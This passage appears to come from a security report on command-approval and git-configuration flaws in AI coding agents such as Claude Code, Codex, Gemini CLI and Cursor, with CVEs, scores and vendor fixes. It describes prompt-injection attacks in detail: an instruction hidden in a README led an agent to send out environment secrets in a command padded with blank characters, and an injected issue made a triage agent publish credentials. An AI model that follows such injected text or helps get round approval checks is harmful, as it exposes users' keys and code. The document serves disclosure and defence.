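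A scorer could reasonably have answered the questions about privileges and user interaction differently. A stranger who publishes a project normally has no account on the developer's machine, which supports "no privileges", and the developer has to obtain the project and start the agent, which supports "interaction required". The version 3.1 score would still have been 7.8, because low privileges and required interaction have the same weight.

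MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-45033* (2026), appeared on 13 May and classifies the weakness as "Incorrect Behavior Order", a category for software that performs steps in the wrong sequence. Here, the error is probably that git reads and applies the hidden configuration before anything has established that the repository is safe to use.

### Git's developers had discussed the problem in 2022

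The technique was at least six years old when GitHub published its advisory. A 2019 blog post about Google Cloud Shell described using hooks in a buried bare repository, and Steven began studying the file-monitor setting, `core.fsmonitor`, in July 2021. Steven told Git's security team that September and published the work on 17 March 2022. The team said that SonarSource researchers Thomas Chauchefoin and Paul Gerste had independently reported similar work, including that `core.fsmonitor` was useful to an attacker.

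Steven described the settings as "features of Git and not bugs" and had the strong impression that Git's security team agreed. On this view, git is at fault if a remote server can alter the `.git` directory during a clone, but if another program runs git in an untrusted repository, that program is responsible. Git's developers fixed a flaw of the first kind in 2014 (CVE-2014-9390). It affected file systems that treat differently spelled names as the same.

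Some of the vendors Steven contacted disagreed and wanted Git to solve the problem for everyone. Steven understood the appeal of one central fix but doubted that git could ever be safe in an untrusted repository. JetBrains and Microsoft instead changed their code editors to use git only after the user had trusted the project.

The argument that these settings are features is stronger for a zip archive than for an embedded repository. Git's manual warns about `.git` directories from untrusted sources, and someone who unpacks an archive has bypassed `git clone`. With an embedded repository, the attacker's configuration arrives through `git clone`, the method the manual recommends. Choo, writing for a group at Google in April 2022, argued that only educating users would break their trust in `git clone`, and that inspecting every project before cloning it was too much to ask.

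Choo proposed that git detect bare repositories inside projects, first to help hosting sites reject them and later to stop git from writing them to disk. Another option was for git to ignore an embedded repository in favour of the one around it. Each would have broken some legitimate uses:

- Johannes Schindelin, a Git developer, pointed out that libgit2, a widely used library for working with git, appeared to keep embedded repositories for its tests.
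- Derrick Stolee, writing from a GitHub address, doubted that such uses should outweigh the protection. But Stolee also noted that these repositories would remain in a project's history unless its maintainers did painful work to remove them.
- Junio Hamano, Git's maintainer, suggested that projects could store their test repositories as archives and unpack them during testing.
- Brian m. carlson preferred to stop git from running configured programs in a bare repository that had no working files. Steven replied that an attacker could give an embedded repository working files, so this wouldn't be an effective fix.

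Git's developers settled on an optional protection, the `safe.bareRepository` setting, and released it in version 2.38.0 in October 2022, more than three and a half years before GitHub's advisory for Copilot CLI. In its April 2022 post, GitHub had also named `core.fsmonitor` as a setting that could run arbitrary commands. The company therefore had public information about both the danger and the remedy before the flaw in its agent came to light, though the people who built Copilot CLI may not have followed that discussion.

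### Which git commands Visual Studio Code approves

Copilot also works as an agent inside VS Code, which has its own rules for terminal commands. According to Microsoft's November 2026 documentation, *Manage approvals and permissions*, common read-only commands run automatically by default, while risky ones such as `rm` need approval. The page doesn't list which git subcommands run automatically. The default value printed in VS Code's *AI settings reference* contains only commands that need approval, and none is a git command.

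Users can find the complete list in the editor. VS Code's *Default settings reference* gives a menu command that opens all the default settings, and *Terminal Issues*, on the project's wiki, describes how to display the approval rules while editing the settings file. Hovering over the check mark beside an approved command should also show which rule allowed it.

The release notes in VS Code's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* (2026) are more specific about git. That version began approving three forms by default:

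- `git ls-files`, which lists the files in git's index
- a "safe" subcommand after `--no-pager`, which turns off the pager
- a "safe" subcommand after `-C` and the name of a folder

Microsoft doesn't specify in these notes which git subcommands are safe or which git options its rules exclude. It does give excluded options for the search tool `rg`, and its wiki explains the general method using `find`, which searches for files. One rule approves `find` automatically, and another requires approval if the command includes an option that can delete files, write them or run other programs. Claude Code used a similar method until version 1.0.93.

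The rule for `-C` matters for hidden repositories because the option makes git start in another folder. OpenAI stopped automatically approving git commands with `-C` in Codex in April 2026. VS Code requires users to trust a project before using agents in it, but that trust covers the whole project, including any repository several folders down that the user may not know about.

Microsoft's documentation also includes an example rule for users to adapt, which is not one of the defaults. It approves `git status` and every command beginning with `git show`, so it allows any option after `git show`, as Codex did before the fix for GitPwned. Another rule can still require approval for a particular option, because VS Code gives rules that require approval precedence over rules that grant it.

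According to VS Code's *Use tools with agents*, Copilot sessions use their own shell tool, and the editor's integrated-terminal controls mainly apply to an older way of running agents, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027. In the newer sessions, Copilot can approve a read-only command before VS Code evaluates the terminal rules, so a user who adds a rule requiring approval for `git status` may still see no prompt. Microsoft recommends a sandbox where prompt injection is a concern, but the settings reference lists it as off by default.

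No public advisory about VS Code's default git rules appears to exist as of early December 2026. Microsoft has fixed other parts of terminal auto-approval. For example, NTCompatible reports that version 1.123.2 fixed a check that misjudged file paths containing unexpanded shell variables. The apparent lack of an advisory is weak evidence that the git rules are sound. Microsoft describes terminal auto-approval as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", so it may fix a bypass as an ordinary bug without publishing an advisory.

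## Gemini CLI: allowlists matched loosely or not enforced

The published flaws in Gemini CLI, Google's open-source agent, concern how it applied its allowlist to commands in general. In 2025, a user who approved one command could unknowingly approve others joined to it. Until April 2026, Gemini CLI also ignored the allowlist in a mode that approves every action automatically. As of early December 2026, no public advisory appears to describe a git option or setting that bypasses the allowlist.

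In late May 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Google/Gemini-Cli package* (2026) contained a single advisory, which isn't about git. The list omits the 2025 flaw, so it isn't reliable by itself, but later disclosures are consistent with it. One finding in Pillar's July series affected Gemini CLI and involved a Docker service outside the sandbox, according to Techzine. In September, Manifold Security reported repository configuration flaws in seven agents. grith names six of them and Security Arsenal's *Malicious .git Configs Hijack Claude Code, Codex, Cursor AI Agents* (2026) adds Cursor's CLI, so Gemini CLI isn't among the seven. The closest report concerns how Gemini CLI searches for the git program on Windows, which Google acknowledged without giving a date for a fix, according to Hyrax (2026).

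One likely reason is that Gemini CLI doesn't exempt git from approval by default. Google's *Policy engine* lists shell commands among the actions that need the user's approval and makes no exception for `git status`. Anthropic and OpenAI chose which git commands their agents would run without asking, so a dangerous option in one of those commands was clearly the vendor's problem. Gemini CLI leaves that choice to the user, so Google could reasonably reply that the user had allowed the command.

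Fewer people now use Gemini CLI. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Google would stop serving it to free users and individual subscribers on 18 June 2026, in favour of Antigravity CLI. Business customers and people with paid API keys kept their access.

### One approval for several commands

The security company Tracebit reported the first flaw on 27 June 2025, two days after Google released Gemini CLI. When Gemini CLI asked about a command, the user could allow that command for the rest of the session. Gemini CLI kept this allowlist only in memory.

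Gemini CLI checked later commands against the allowlist by their "root" command, roughly the name of the program at the start. SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* explains that if a line began with an approved command, Gemini CLI could also run a different command joined to it by an operator such as a semicolon. For example, if a user had approved `git`, the agent could have run `git status; npm test` without asking about `npm test`.

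Tracebit's demonstration used the search tool `grep` rather than git. The researchers prepared a project with a harmless Python file and a README, and hid an instruction for the model in the README's full text of the GNU General Public License. An experienced developer would recognise the licence within a few words and stop reading, but the model would process the whole file.

The instruction first led the model to propose an ordinary `grep` search of the README. A user would probably approve this, and might approve `grep` for the whole session because a search often takes several attempts. The next command also began with `grep`, but then sent the user's environment variables, which can contain passwords and keys, to an outside server.

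Gemini CLI normally displays every command it runs, including those it approves automatically. Tracebit hid the harmful part of its command by putting a long run of blank characters in front of it, so the screen showed only the search. The blanks made the user less likely to notice the theft and replace the stolen keys. The command didn't need them to run, since the data was sent before a user could read the line.

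A developer who had approved `git` for the session faced the same risk. The attacker could have started the line with a harmless git command, without an unusual option, altered variable or hidden repository. The developer still had to open the attacker's project and approve the line's first program for the session, and the model had to follow the injected text.

Google first rated the report P2 for priority and S4 for severity, then raised the ratings to P1 and S1 on 23 July. Two days later it released the fix in version 0.1.14, which shows the whole command and prompts the user to approve each additional program. Before the release, several other people had independently found at least the flaw in command matching.

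In its reply to Tracebit, Google stressed that Gemini CLI offers several sandboxes and displays a permanent red warning when the user runs without one. However, Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default. Users who see the warning learn that commands are unconfined, but not that approving `grep` or `git` could let other programs run too.

Tracebit also examined Claude Code and Codex. Neither appeared vulnerable to the attack, and Tracebit credited their more robust command parsing. Their checkers could still have other weaknesses, and RyotaK found eight ways to bypass Claude Code's the same year. Gemini CLI still had parsing problems after version 0.1.14. Mint Security's *Agent sandboxes can break* describes how Gemini CLI's checker missed a redirection attached to an allowed command, a flaw Google fixed in January 2026.

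### Two flaws in one advisory

Google's advisory of 24 April 2026, which OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces, gives two flaws a single score of 10.0, the maximum. Google says the impact is limited to headless mode, in which Gemini CLI runs without a person to respond to its prompts, typically on a build server.

In an interactive session, Gemini CLI loaded a project's settings only after the user had trusted the folder. The first flaw was that in headless mode it trusted the folder automatically and loaded settings and environment variables from the project's `.gemini` directory. A stranger could therefore run code on the server by including such settings in a pull request that a headless job reviewed.

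Meged reported this flaw to Google. According to Novee's report, which The Hacker News quotes, the attacker's code ran before the sandbox started. The model didn't need to propose a command, so it made no difference whether the allowlist contained git, another program or nothing.

The second flaw did involve the allowlist, but only in `--yolo` mode, which approves every action automatically. In this mode, Gemini CLI would run any command, even if a project's maintainers had configured it to allow only `echo`, for example. If they had allowed only git, an injected instruction could still have led the agent to run other programs.

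On a build server, nobody is there to approve commands, so Gemini CLI denies any that need approval. Maintainers could turn on automatic approval to keep a job running and use an allowlist to restrict what the job could do. Google recommended a strict allowlist for jobs that sort publicly submitted issues, but Gemini CLI didn't enforce allowlists when automatic approval was on.

### From a public issue to Google's own code

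Lisichkin, who found the allowlist flaw for Pillar Security, tested it on a job that Google used to sort new issues in several of its repositories. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how an issue in one of them, google/draco, led the agent to publish the job's credentials in that issue. Pillar erased the text and reported the leak on 16 April. Google disabled the job in several repositories the next day.

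The researchers then looked at Gemini CLI's own repository. Its maintainers had kept the job's GitHub token out of the agent's environment because the job processed untrusted text. But the step that fetched the project had saved the token in `.git/config`, which the agent could read. This attack took a credential from the repository configuration, whereas the earlier cases used the configuration to make git start a program. An attacker could have used the stolen token to start a second job with permission to change the project's code, and so altered the software that Gemini CLI's users install.

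Pillar demonstrated the whole attack on copies of the two jobs in its own GitHub organisation. It also relaxed Google's instructions to the model, because it wanted to show what an attacker could do after a successful injection. The demonstration therefore doesn't show how easily an attacker could have misled the agent in the real repository. The earlier leak is better evidence of this, because it happened in one of Google's live jobs. According to Lisichkin, the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, but followed Pillar's instruction, which never mentioned secrets.

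### A CVE for one of the two flaws

Google's advisory had no CVE when it appeared; CVE-2026-12537 followed on 24 June. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes only the attack through a project's settings, not the allowlist flaw, though it links to Google's advisory, which covers both. It credits Meged and Devansh Batham, while Google's original advisory credits Meged and Lisichkin. SecurityWeek's *Gemini CLI Vulnerability Could Have Led to Code Execution, Supply Chain Attack*, published before the CVE, attributes the score of 10 to the allowlist flaw.

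Lisichkin likewise writes that the critical rating reflects the allowlist bypass. This is doubtful because the CVE record describes only the trust flaw and also gives a score of 10. Google chose the most severe ratings for the advisory as a whole: a simple attack over the network, with no privileges or user interaction required, and full damage beyond the vulnerable component. The CVSS 3.1 formula then gives 1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89), or about 10.7, which is capped at 10.

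The assessment of user interaction is easier to defend here than for a developer's laptop, because a stranger can open an issue or pull request and the job may start by itself. In the CVE record, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency classified this attack as automatable, unlike the git-hook attack on Cursor, but recorded no exploitation.

### What version 0.39.1 changed

Version 0.39.1 fixed both flaws. In headless mode, Gemini CLI now loads a project's settings only if the maintainers have explicitly trusted the folder, and it applies the allowlist in `--yolo` mode. Google's GitHub Action for running Gemini CLI uses the latest version by default, but maintainers who had pinned an older version had to update it themselves.

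The trust fix still depends on the maintainers' judgement. Google warned that jobs relying on the old behaviour would no longer load their project's settings. Maintainers can make these jobs load the settings again by setting a variable that marks the folder as trusted. Google tells them to set it whether a job's input is trusted or untrusted, but to follow its security guidance first if the input is untrusted. A maintainer who only wants a broken job to work again could set the variable, skip the guidance and bring back the original risk.

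Lisichkin warns that even with the allowlist fix, any allowed program that can read files could reveal a token stored in `.git/config`. Allowing every git command creates the same problem, because git can display its own configuration. Lisichkin recommends configuring the step that fetches the project so that it doesn't save the token there.

### How Google's rules match git commands

Git is one of Google's standard examples of an allowed command. Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)* shows how to permit only `git` and `npm`, and explains that permitting `git` covers `git status` and `git log`. This setting limits which commands the agent can run. A user can let a command run without a prompt by writing a rule in the policy engine. Google's introductory example of such a rule in late May 2026 was for `git status`.

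These rules match the beginning of a command, and Google describes no separate check on git's options. Gemini CLI does split joined commands and check each part. In its default mode, this should produce the following results:

| Command the model proposes | With a rule allowing `git status` | With a rule allowing `git` |
|---|---|---|
| `git status --short` | Runs | Runs |
| `git log --stat` | Asks the user | Runs |
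| `git -C docs status` | Asks the user | Runs |
| `git push` | Asks the user | Runs |
| `git status && npm test` | Asks the user | Asks the user |

The rule for `git status` gives some protection against git's general options, such as `-C` and `-c`. These come before the subcommand, so a command that uses them no longer begins with `git status`. Options after the subcommand don't affect the match, so a user who allowed `git show` would also allow the kind of option that Pillar used against Codex. The rule is matched only against the command, so it doesn't detect a program named in the repository configuration.

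Users can write a regular expression to exclude particular options, but RyotaK bypassed that method in Claude Code by shortening an option's name. Such an expression is also easy to get wrong in Gemini CLI, which compares it with a structured record of the command and its other arguments. The symbols `^` and `$` therefore match the start and end of the whole record, not the command.

Users also have to set the order of their rules. Unlike Claude Code and Codex, Gemini CLI applies the matching rule with the highest priority, even if a lower-priority rule would block the command. Google assigns each source of rules a base number and adds the rule's priority divided by 1,000. The base number for a user's own rules is 4, so a user's rule with priority 100 ranks at 4.100. Google's examples include a rule that allows `git status` and another that asks before every git command, both with priority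 100. A user who copies both should give one a higher priority.

In `--yolo` mode, a built-in rule allows every action, and a user's rule allowing `git status` doesn't cancel it. According to Google's description of rule priorities, a user who relies on policy rules to restrict this mode would also need a rule that denies other shell commands.

Google earlier suggested allowing `git` while blocking `git push`, but warned that such blocks relied on simple text matching and were "not a security mechanism". It advised users to list the commands they wanted to allow instead. For git, listing individual subcommands works better, because an entry for `git` alone also allows commands that publish or delete work.

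## Git commands that agents run before asking anything

Coding agents run some git commands in the background, usually at startup, to check the current branch and which files have changed. These commands are issued by the agent's own program rather than generated by the model. They don't go through the command checker, so no allowlist applies and the user sees no approval prompt. If the repository configuration specifies a program, git may start it before the developer has typed anything.

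### Claude Code ran git before the trust question

Nizry, a vulnerability researcher at the software company Sonar, logged the files Claude Code opened and the commands it started before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. One of those commands was `git status`, which can run the program named in Git's file-monitor setting. A project prepared by an attacker could therefore run the attacker's program before the user could answer the trust question. The attack needed no prompt injection because it did not involve the model.

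Microsoft and JetBrains had already fixed the same mistake by making their code editors wait for the user's trust before running git. The mistake affected Visual Studio Code before version 1.63.1 (CVE-2021-43891) and JetBrains editors before version 2021.3.1 (CVE-2022-24346).

Anthropic's first fix was narrower. Version 2.0.34 of Claude Code, from 5 November 2025, no longer ran `git status` before the user accepted the trust prompt. But Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other git commands before that point. They looked up details such as the address of the project's server, the user's email address and the files changed in the last 1,000 commits.

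None of the five was obviously exploitable. Nizry considered the pager setting, which had no effect, and an external comparison program, which `git log` uses only when an option requests it. Nizry eventually succeeded with signatures. A commit can carry a cryptographic signature, and git can be configured to check signatures as it lists commits. Git runs a separate program for the check, and the repository configuration can name that program. The attacker's project needed a signed commit, which the attacker could get by copying an existing public project.

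Anthropic had fixed this second route by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71. According to Nizry, Anthropic's patches now hold back functions that run commands or load dangerous settings until the user trusts the folder. Sonar published the findings on 30 April 2026.

The git routes needed a prepared `.git` directory, which a clone does not copy. Nizry writes that cloning or downloading a malicious project and starting Claude Code in it would have been enough for an attack. That is true of another flaw in the same post, in which Claude Code ran commands from the project's `.claude/settings.json` file, which a clone does copy, before asking about trust.

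Anthropic had fixed a different startup flaw a few months earlier, in Claude Code version 1.0.105. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59041* (2025), Claude Code read the user's email address from git and inserted it into a shell command without neutralising special characters. Because a repository's configuration can set that address, an attacker could put a command in it. Blocking git settings that name programs would not have helped, because the email address is only text to git, and Claude Code passed it to the shell.

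### Eight findings in seven agents

On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published "GitSpawn", a set of eight findings by its researcher Francisco Rosales. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that four of the eight flaws were still unpatched that day. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) lists the seven agents:

- Claude Code, with two findings
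- OpenAI's Codex
- Cursor's command-line agent
- goose, a general-purpose agent that runs on the user's machine
- Hermes Agent from Nous Research
- Qwen Code from Alibaba
- Grok Build from xAI

Seven of the findings involve the file-monitor setting that Nizry used. The eighth, in Claude Code, involves a different git setting, which Manifold has not named. Manifold described five of the findings in detail and said it had seen the same pattern in other agents.

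When a developer starts an agent in the attacker's folder, the agent runs a command such as `git status` or `git diff` to gather context, and git runs the program named in the repository configuration. That program may find, among other things, the API keys the agent uses to access its model.

A sandbox didn't help, because these agents sandboxed only the commands that the model proposed. The agent's own process started git outside the sandbox, so the helper program also ran outside it. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) quotes Rosales as saying that the "permission model never sees" these calls.

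The user's part in the attack varied between agents. In goose, the attack worked only when the user ran `goose review`, which reviews changes in a project. OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026) explains that goose then ran `git diff` before contacting a model, without removing the attacker's settings.

Accounts of Hermes Agent disagree about when the program ran. VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* says that it ran after the user opened the project and sent any message, whereas HOL's *CVE-2026-71963* says that it could run before the first message. The difference matters to someone who opens an unfamiliar folder only to look around, but it changes little for most users, who start an agent to send it a message.

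### The project must arrive with its `.git` directory

The main limit on GitSpawn is that the attacker must deliver the project as files, with the `.git` directory intact, because cloning, fetching and pulling don't copy the sender's repository configuration. Every demonstration in Manifold's post used a zip archive, but a shared drive, synchronised folder or USB stick would also work.

This makes GitSpawn better suited to attacking a particular person or company than large numbers of strangers, because a link to a public repository isn't enough. Digital Matters points out that web agencies often receive an old client site as a folder, since the client never had a repository address. It gives no figures for how often this happens, but an attacker posing as a client could plausibly send such a folder. Once the developer opens it, the attack also has a better chance of working than prompt injection,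 because there is no model that might refuse.

Digital Matters calls cloning "the safe act". That is right for this route but too broad as general advice, because a clone can contain a hidden bare repository, as in the Copilot CLI case. The agent's startup commands normally run in the folder the developer opens, so a hidden repository would affect them only if the developer started the agent inside it.

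Manifold had also published a different Cursor flaw on 10 August 2026 that did work through a clone. It was in a feature that gives the agent its own worktree, an extra working folder attached to the same repository, which keeps the agent's changes separate from the developer's files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, a cloned project could run arbitrary commands before Cursor asked the user whether to trust it. The commands ran outside the sandbox even if the user had turned it on. Cursor fixed the early execution three days after the 20 July report. It then closed the report as "informative", meaning it saw no security impact, and published no advisory.

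For GitSpawn, OpenAI advises users who can't update to avoid opening archives or copied folders that contain an attacker's repository configuration. HOL recommends cloning the project again from a trusted server into a new folder, and replacing any model-provider keys if a vulnerable version of Hermes Agent has already opened the old folder. Changing the file-monitor setting in the user's global git configuration doesn't help, because the repository's own value overrides it.

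### What each vendor did

Manifold sent its reports between 26 June and 20 July 2026. According to paddo, vendors closed five of them as duplicates of other people's reports. The table shows the status of each flaw in early December 2026 and includes two Codex flaws that OpenAI disclosed on the same day as GitSpawn. "June–July" means that the exact date is not public.

| Product and type of flaw | Reported in 2026 | Vendor's response | Fixed version | CVE |
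|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, file-monitor setting | 26 June | Closed the report as a duplicate and patched the flaw | 2.1.196 | None known |
| Claude Code, another git setting | 15 July | Closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket | None known | None known |
| Codex CLI and Desktop, file-monitor setting | June–July (Manifold) | Patched the flaw and published a CVE | CLI 0.131.0; Desktop 26.519.22136 (macOS) or 26.519.21041 (Windows) | CVE-2026-19592 |
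| Codex Desktop, filter setting | 2 June | Patched the flaw and published a CVE | 26.519.22136 (macOS) or 26.519.21041 (Windows) | CVE-2026-19593 |
| Codex Desktop, hooks setting | Not public | Patched the flaw and published a CVE | Patched | CVE-2026-19590 |
| Cursor's command-line agent, file-monitor setting | June–July | Closed the report as a duplicate and patched the flaw | Patched, version not public | None known |
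| goose, file-monitor setting | June–July | Acknowledged the report and patched the flaw | 1.44.0 | CVE-2026-72718 |
| Hermes Agent, file-monitor setting | June–July | Did not assess the report before publication, then merged a fix on 2 September | Probably 0.21.1 | CVE-2026-71963 |
| Qwen Code, file-monitor setting | June–July | Accepted the report | None known | None known |
| Grok Build, file-monitor setting | June–July | Closed the report as a duplicate of one it had called "informative" | None known | None known |

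### Claude Code: the same setting again

Manifold found that Claude Code 2.1.193, from 25 June 2026, once again let the file-monitor setting start a program before the user had accepted the trust prompt. Anthropic had stopped this in November 2025 by delaying `git status`. The public accounts don't explain why the problem came back. A later change may have moved that call, or a new feature may have run git early.

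Version 2.1.196 blocked the route again. paddo tested version 2.1.259 on a new repository whose file-monitor setting pointed to a harmless script that recorded each run. The script didn't run when Claude Code started but did run after a plain `git status` in the same folder, which confirmed that the test setup worked.

The test used Claude Code's print mode, which answers one request and exits without showing the trust question. The test therefore shows that the setting had no effect, but it doesn't show that Claude Code waits for trust before running git. According to grith, Claude Code now blanks the file-monitor setting on every git call, which would explain the result.

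The second flaw was still open in version 2.1.252 on 1 September. A Digital Matters article dated 28 September calls it unresolved "nine days on" and advises readers to use version 2.1.265 or later. Nine days after Manifold's disclosure would be 10 September, so this status may be older than the article. The advice to update doesn't show that version 2.1.265 fixes the second flaw.

paddo read Anthropic's release notes for versions 2.0.34 and 2.1.196, and for every later version up to early September, and found no mention of git, the file-monitor setting or the trust question. Anthropic could also fix the second flaw without mentioning it in the release notes.

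### Codex: three settings and three CVEs

According to OpenAI's own records, current versions of Codex were already fixed at publication, although some coverage of GitSpawn listed Codex as still exploitable. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), which reproduces one of those records, gives 0.131.0 as the first fixed version of Codex CLI. OpenAI had reached version 0.136.0 by June, so the fix was available at least two months before the CVE. Versions before 0.131.0 remained vulnerable.

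The flaw was that Codex collected information about a repository without disabling its file-monitor setting. OpenAI's February patch for GitPwned did not fix this, because it changed how Codex judged commands that the model proposed.

The other two records cover only Codex Desktop, the graphical version. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) describes a flaw involving git filters, which are programs that convert a file's contents before git stores or compares them. A repository's configuration can name a filter, and another setting can affect which files git applies it to. When a user opened an attacker's folder, Codex checked it for changed files, which could cause git to run the filter.

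OpenAI received the report of that flaw through Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack products for prizes. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting Remote Code* (2026) credits Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs and dates the report to 2 June. The third flaw, in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026), involved a setting that controls where git looks for its hooks. Codex's automatic git operations could run a hook from a folder the attacker had chosen.

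Disabling the file-monitor setting would have left both of these routes open. All three flaws have the same delivery limit as Manifold's findings.

OpenAI credited three research groups unrelated to Manifold. Manifold's Codex report was probably one of the five duplicates, since paddo's account identifies only four others. paddo also notes that none of the three CVEs appears among the security advisories in Codex's repository, so someone who follows only that page would have missed them.

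### Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build

Manifold contacted the Hermes Agent project six times through five channels, but nobody assessed the report before publication. The developers merged a fix on 2 September, one day after the findings became public. This suggests the obstacle was getting someone's attention rather than making the repair.

According to HOL, the patch overrides the setting in the report as well as settings for hooks, pagers, text editors and the programs that supply passwords. For commands that display differences between files, it adds one option that turns off external comparison programs and another that turns off text-conversion programs. The developers' tests showed that either option alone left the other kind of program active. They also tested ten ways Hermes Agent's automatic git calls could start a program, and the patch blocked all ten.

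Version 0.21.0 doesn't include the fix, but part of the CVE's data wrongly marks it as fixed. In OSV's *CVE-2026-71963* (2026), the list of affected releases ends with the 31 August release, and a separate field correctly gives 0.21.0 as the last affected version. A scanner that reads the wrong field could report that users of 0.21.0 don't need to do anything.

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.21.1 (v2026.9.7)* (2026) says the 7 September release includes the changes made to the main code since 0.21.0. It doesn't mention the security fix, but the fix was merged five days earlier and should be included. Releasebot's *Nous Research Release Notes* (2026) shows that Hermes Agent had reached version 0.23.4 by 25 November, so anyone who has updated recently is very likely protected.

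It is less clear whether Qwen Code has fixed the flaw. Manifold confirmed it in version 0.22.3 on 1 September, after Alibaba's security team had accepted the report. QwenLM's *Release v0.23.2*, from later that month, lists no fix for it. The agent had reached version 0.26.9 by 7 November, according to FreshPorts' *qwen-code* (2026), and a release in between may have included an unannounced fix.

The last public test of Grok Build, Manifold's from 1 September, confirmed the flaw in version 1.0.13. xAI had already received a report of the same problem on 1 July and closed it as "informative". Users of either agent can't rely on any version being safe, so the safest course is not to open a folder from somebody else that already contains a `.git` directory.

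### Similar attacks, different scores

These flaws have similar preconditions, but their severity scores range from 7.0 to 9.8.

| CVE | Product | Score | CVSS version | Attack vector | Privileges needed | User has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-72718 | goose | 7.0 | 4.0 | Local | Low | Yes |
| CVE-2026-71963 | Hermes Agent | 8.6 | 4.0 | Network | None | Yes |
| CVE-2026-19592 | Codex CLI and Desktop | 7.3 | 3.1 | Local | Low | Yes |
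| CVE-2026-19593 | Codex Desktop | 9.8 | 3.1 | Network | None | No |

goose and Hermes Agent have almost the same flaw. The scorer for goose treated it as a local attack by someone who already had limited rights on the machine, while the scorer for Hermes Agent assumed a remote attacker with no rights. CVSS guidance favours "local" in such a case, but "none" is the better answer on privileges, since the attacker needs no account on the machine.

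The 9.8 score is the hardest to defend. It was calculated as if the user didn't have to do anything, but OpenAI says in the same record that the user must open the attacker's folder. Zero Day Initiative also says the attack requires user interaction. Correcting this alone would lower the score to 8.8, and also treating the attack as local would lower it to 7.8. The filter flaw is therefore probably no more dangerous than the file-monitor flaw in the same product, despite scoring 2.5 points higher.

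### A similar flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix

A month after GitSpawn, GitLab's researchers disclosed a related flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix Studio, a desktop git program for developers who work with coding agents. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) reports that an attacker's code could run when a developer viewed the changes in a file, even though the program's makers had already tried to prevent such attacks.

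The program disabled the file-monitor setting and git's automatic maintenance whenever it ran git. It also turned off external comparison and text-conversion programs for diffs. It didn't turn off filters, the feature behind CVE-2026-19593, and a comment in its code described this gap.

Filters are harder to disable than the file monitor because their settings have no fixed name. An attacker can give a filter any name and use `.gitattributes` to assign it to particular files in the project, so a program that overrides a fixed list of settings can't cover every possible filter.

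The attack has the same delivery limit as GitSpawn, because the filter's command is in `.git/config`, even though a clone does copy `.gitattributes`.

The flaw, CVE-2026-102437, is fixed in version 2.21.0 of the desktop program and version 1.39.3 of the npm package. GitLab found the same class of flaw in several widely used coding agents, but this was the first it disclosed in full.

### Borrowed trust and the wrong git program

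Making an agent wait until the user trusts a folder protects the user only if the agent identifies the folder correctly. CVE-2026-40068 was a flaw in how Claude Code did this. Claude Code's trust normally covers a whole repository, and an extra worktree contains a small file that points to the repository it belongs to. By forging this file, an attacker could make Claude Code apply the trust the user had given another folder to the attacker's own. The user would then have no chance to refuse, even if Claude Code ran nothing before trust was in place.

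Digital Matters describes a second worktree flaw in Claude Code, a path confusion bug tracked as CVE-2026-55607. It affected versions 2.1.38 to 2.1.162, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163 in June 2026. An attacker could deliver the exploit through a clone, so avoiding zip archives would not have protected the user.

An agent also has to start the right program when it runs git, because the operating system or the agent must match the name `git` to a program on disk. The security company Datadog found that a project's settings could change which git program Claude Code started. Overriding dangerous git settings does not protect against this, because the program that receives the overrides may not be git.

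The security company Mindgard found a similar flaw in Cursor for Windows and reported it on 15 December 2025. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that Cursor had released neither a patch nor an advisory by July, when Mindgard published its findings.

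## How the fixes differ, and what vendors decline to fix

Vendors have fixed these flaws in six main ways, and most agents now combine several. Three change how the command checker handles a command's text. The other three restrict what the agent can write, which settings git uses, or what programs started by git can do.

| Fix | What it stops | What it misses | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
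| Blocking known dangerous options | The options on the vendor's list | Other options and spellings, and anything outside the command text | Few extra prompts |
| Allowing only exact command forms | Unfamiliar options and spellings | Anything outside the command text | Prompts for harmless variants |
| Asking when the checker can't parse a command | Text whose meaning the checker would have to guess | Commands that it parses correctly but misjudges | More prompts, and stalled jobs where nobody can answer |
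| Protecting `.git` from writes | Hooks and settings that the agent would plant | Hooks and settings that arrive with the project | Some git work has to leave the sandbox |
| Overriding risky git settings on every call | Programs named in those settings | Settings that the vendor didn't list | Slower status checks, and hooks that don't run |
| Confining whatever git starts | Most damage, whatever started the program | Programs that git starts outside the sandbox | Restricted network access and more set-up |

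### Rules about the text of a command

OpenAI's patch for GitPwned combined a denylist of options for `git log` with an allowlist for `git branch`. The denylist interrupts the user less, because `git log` has dozens of harmless display options, but the vendor has to review every new version of git. GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.55.0?* (2026) describes a new `git log` option that limits the width of the graph, which a denylist would have allowed even if the vendor had never reviewed it. With an allowlist, the agent asks for approval of new options even when they are harmless. GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026) describes a `--forked` option for `git branch` that only filters the list of branches, and the agent would ask about it until the vendor added it to the allowlist.

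Both rules depend only on the command itself. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent should also consider the folder, the configuration and the possible side effects. For git, the checker would have to work out which repository git will find and then read that repository's settings. Claude Code partly addresses this by asking the user to approve commands that change folders and then run git.

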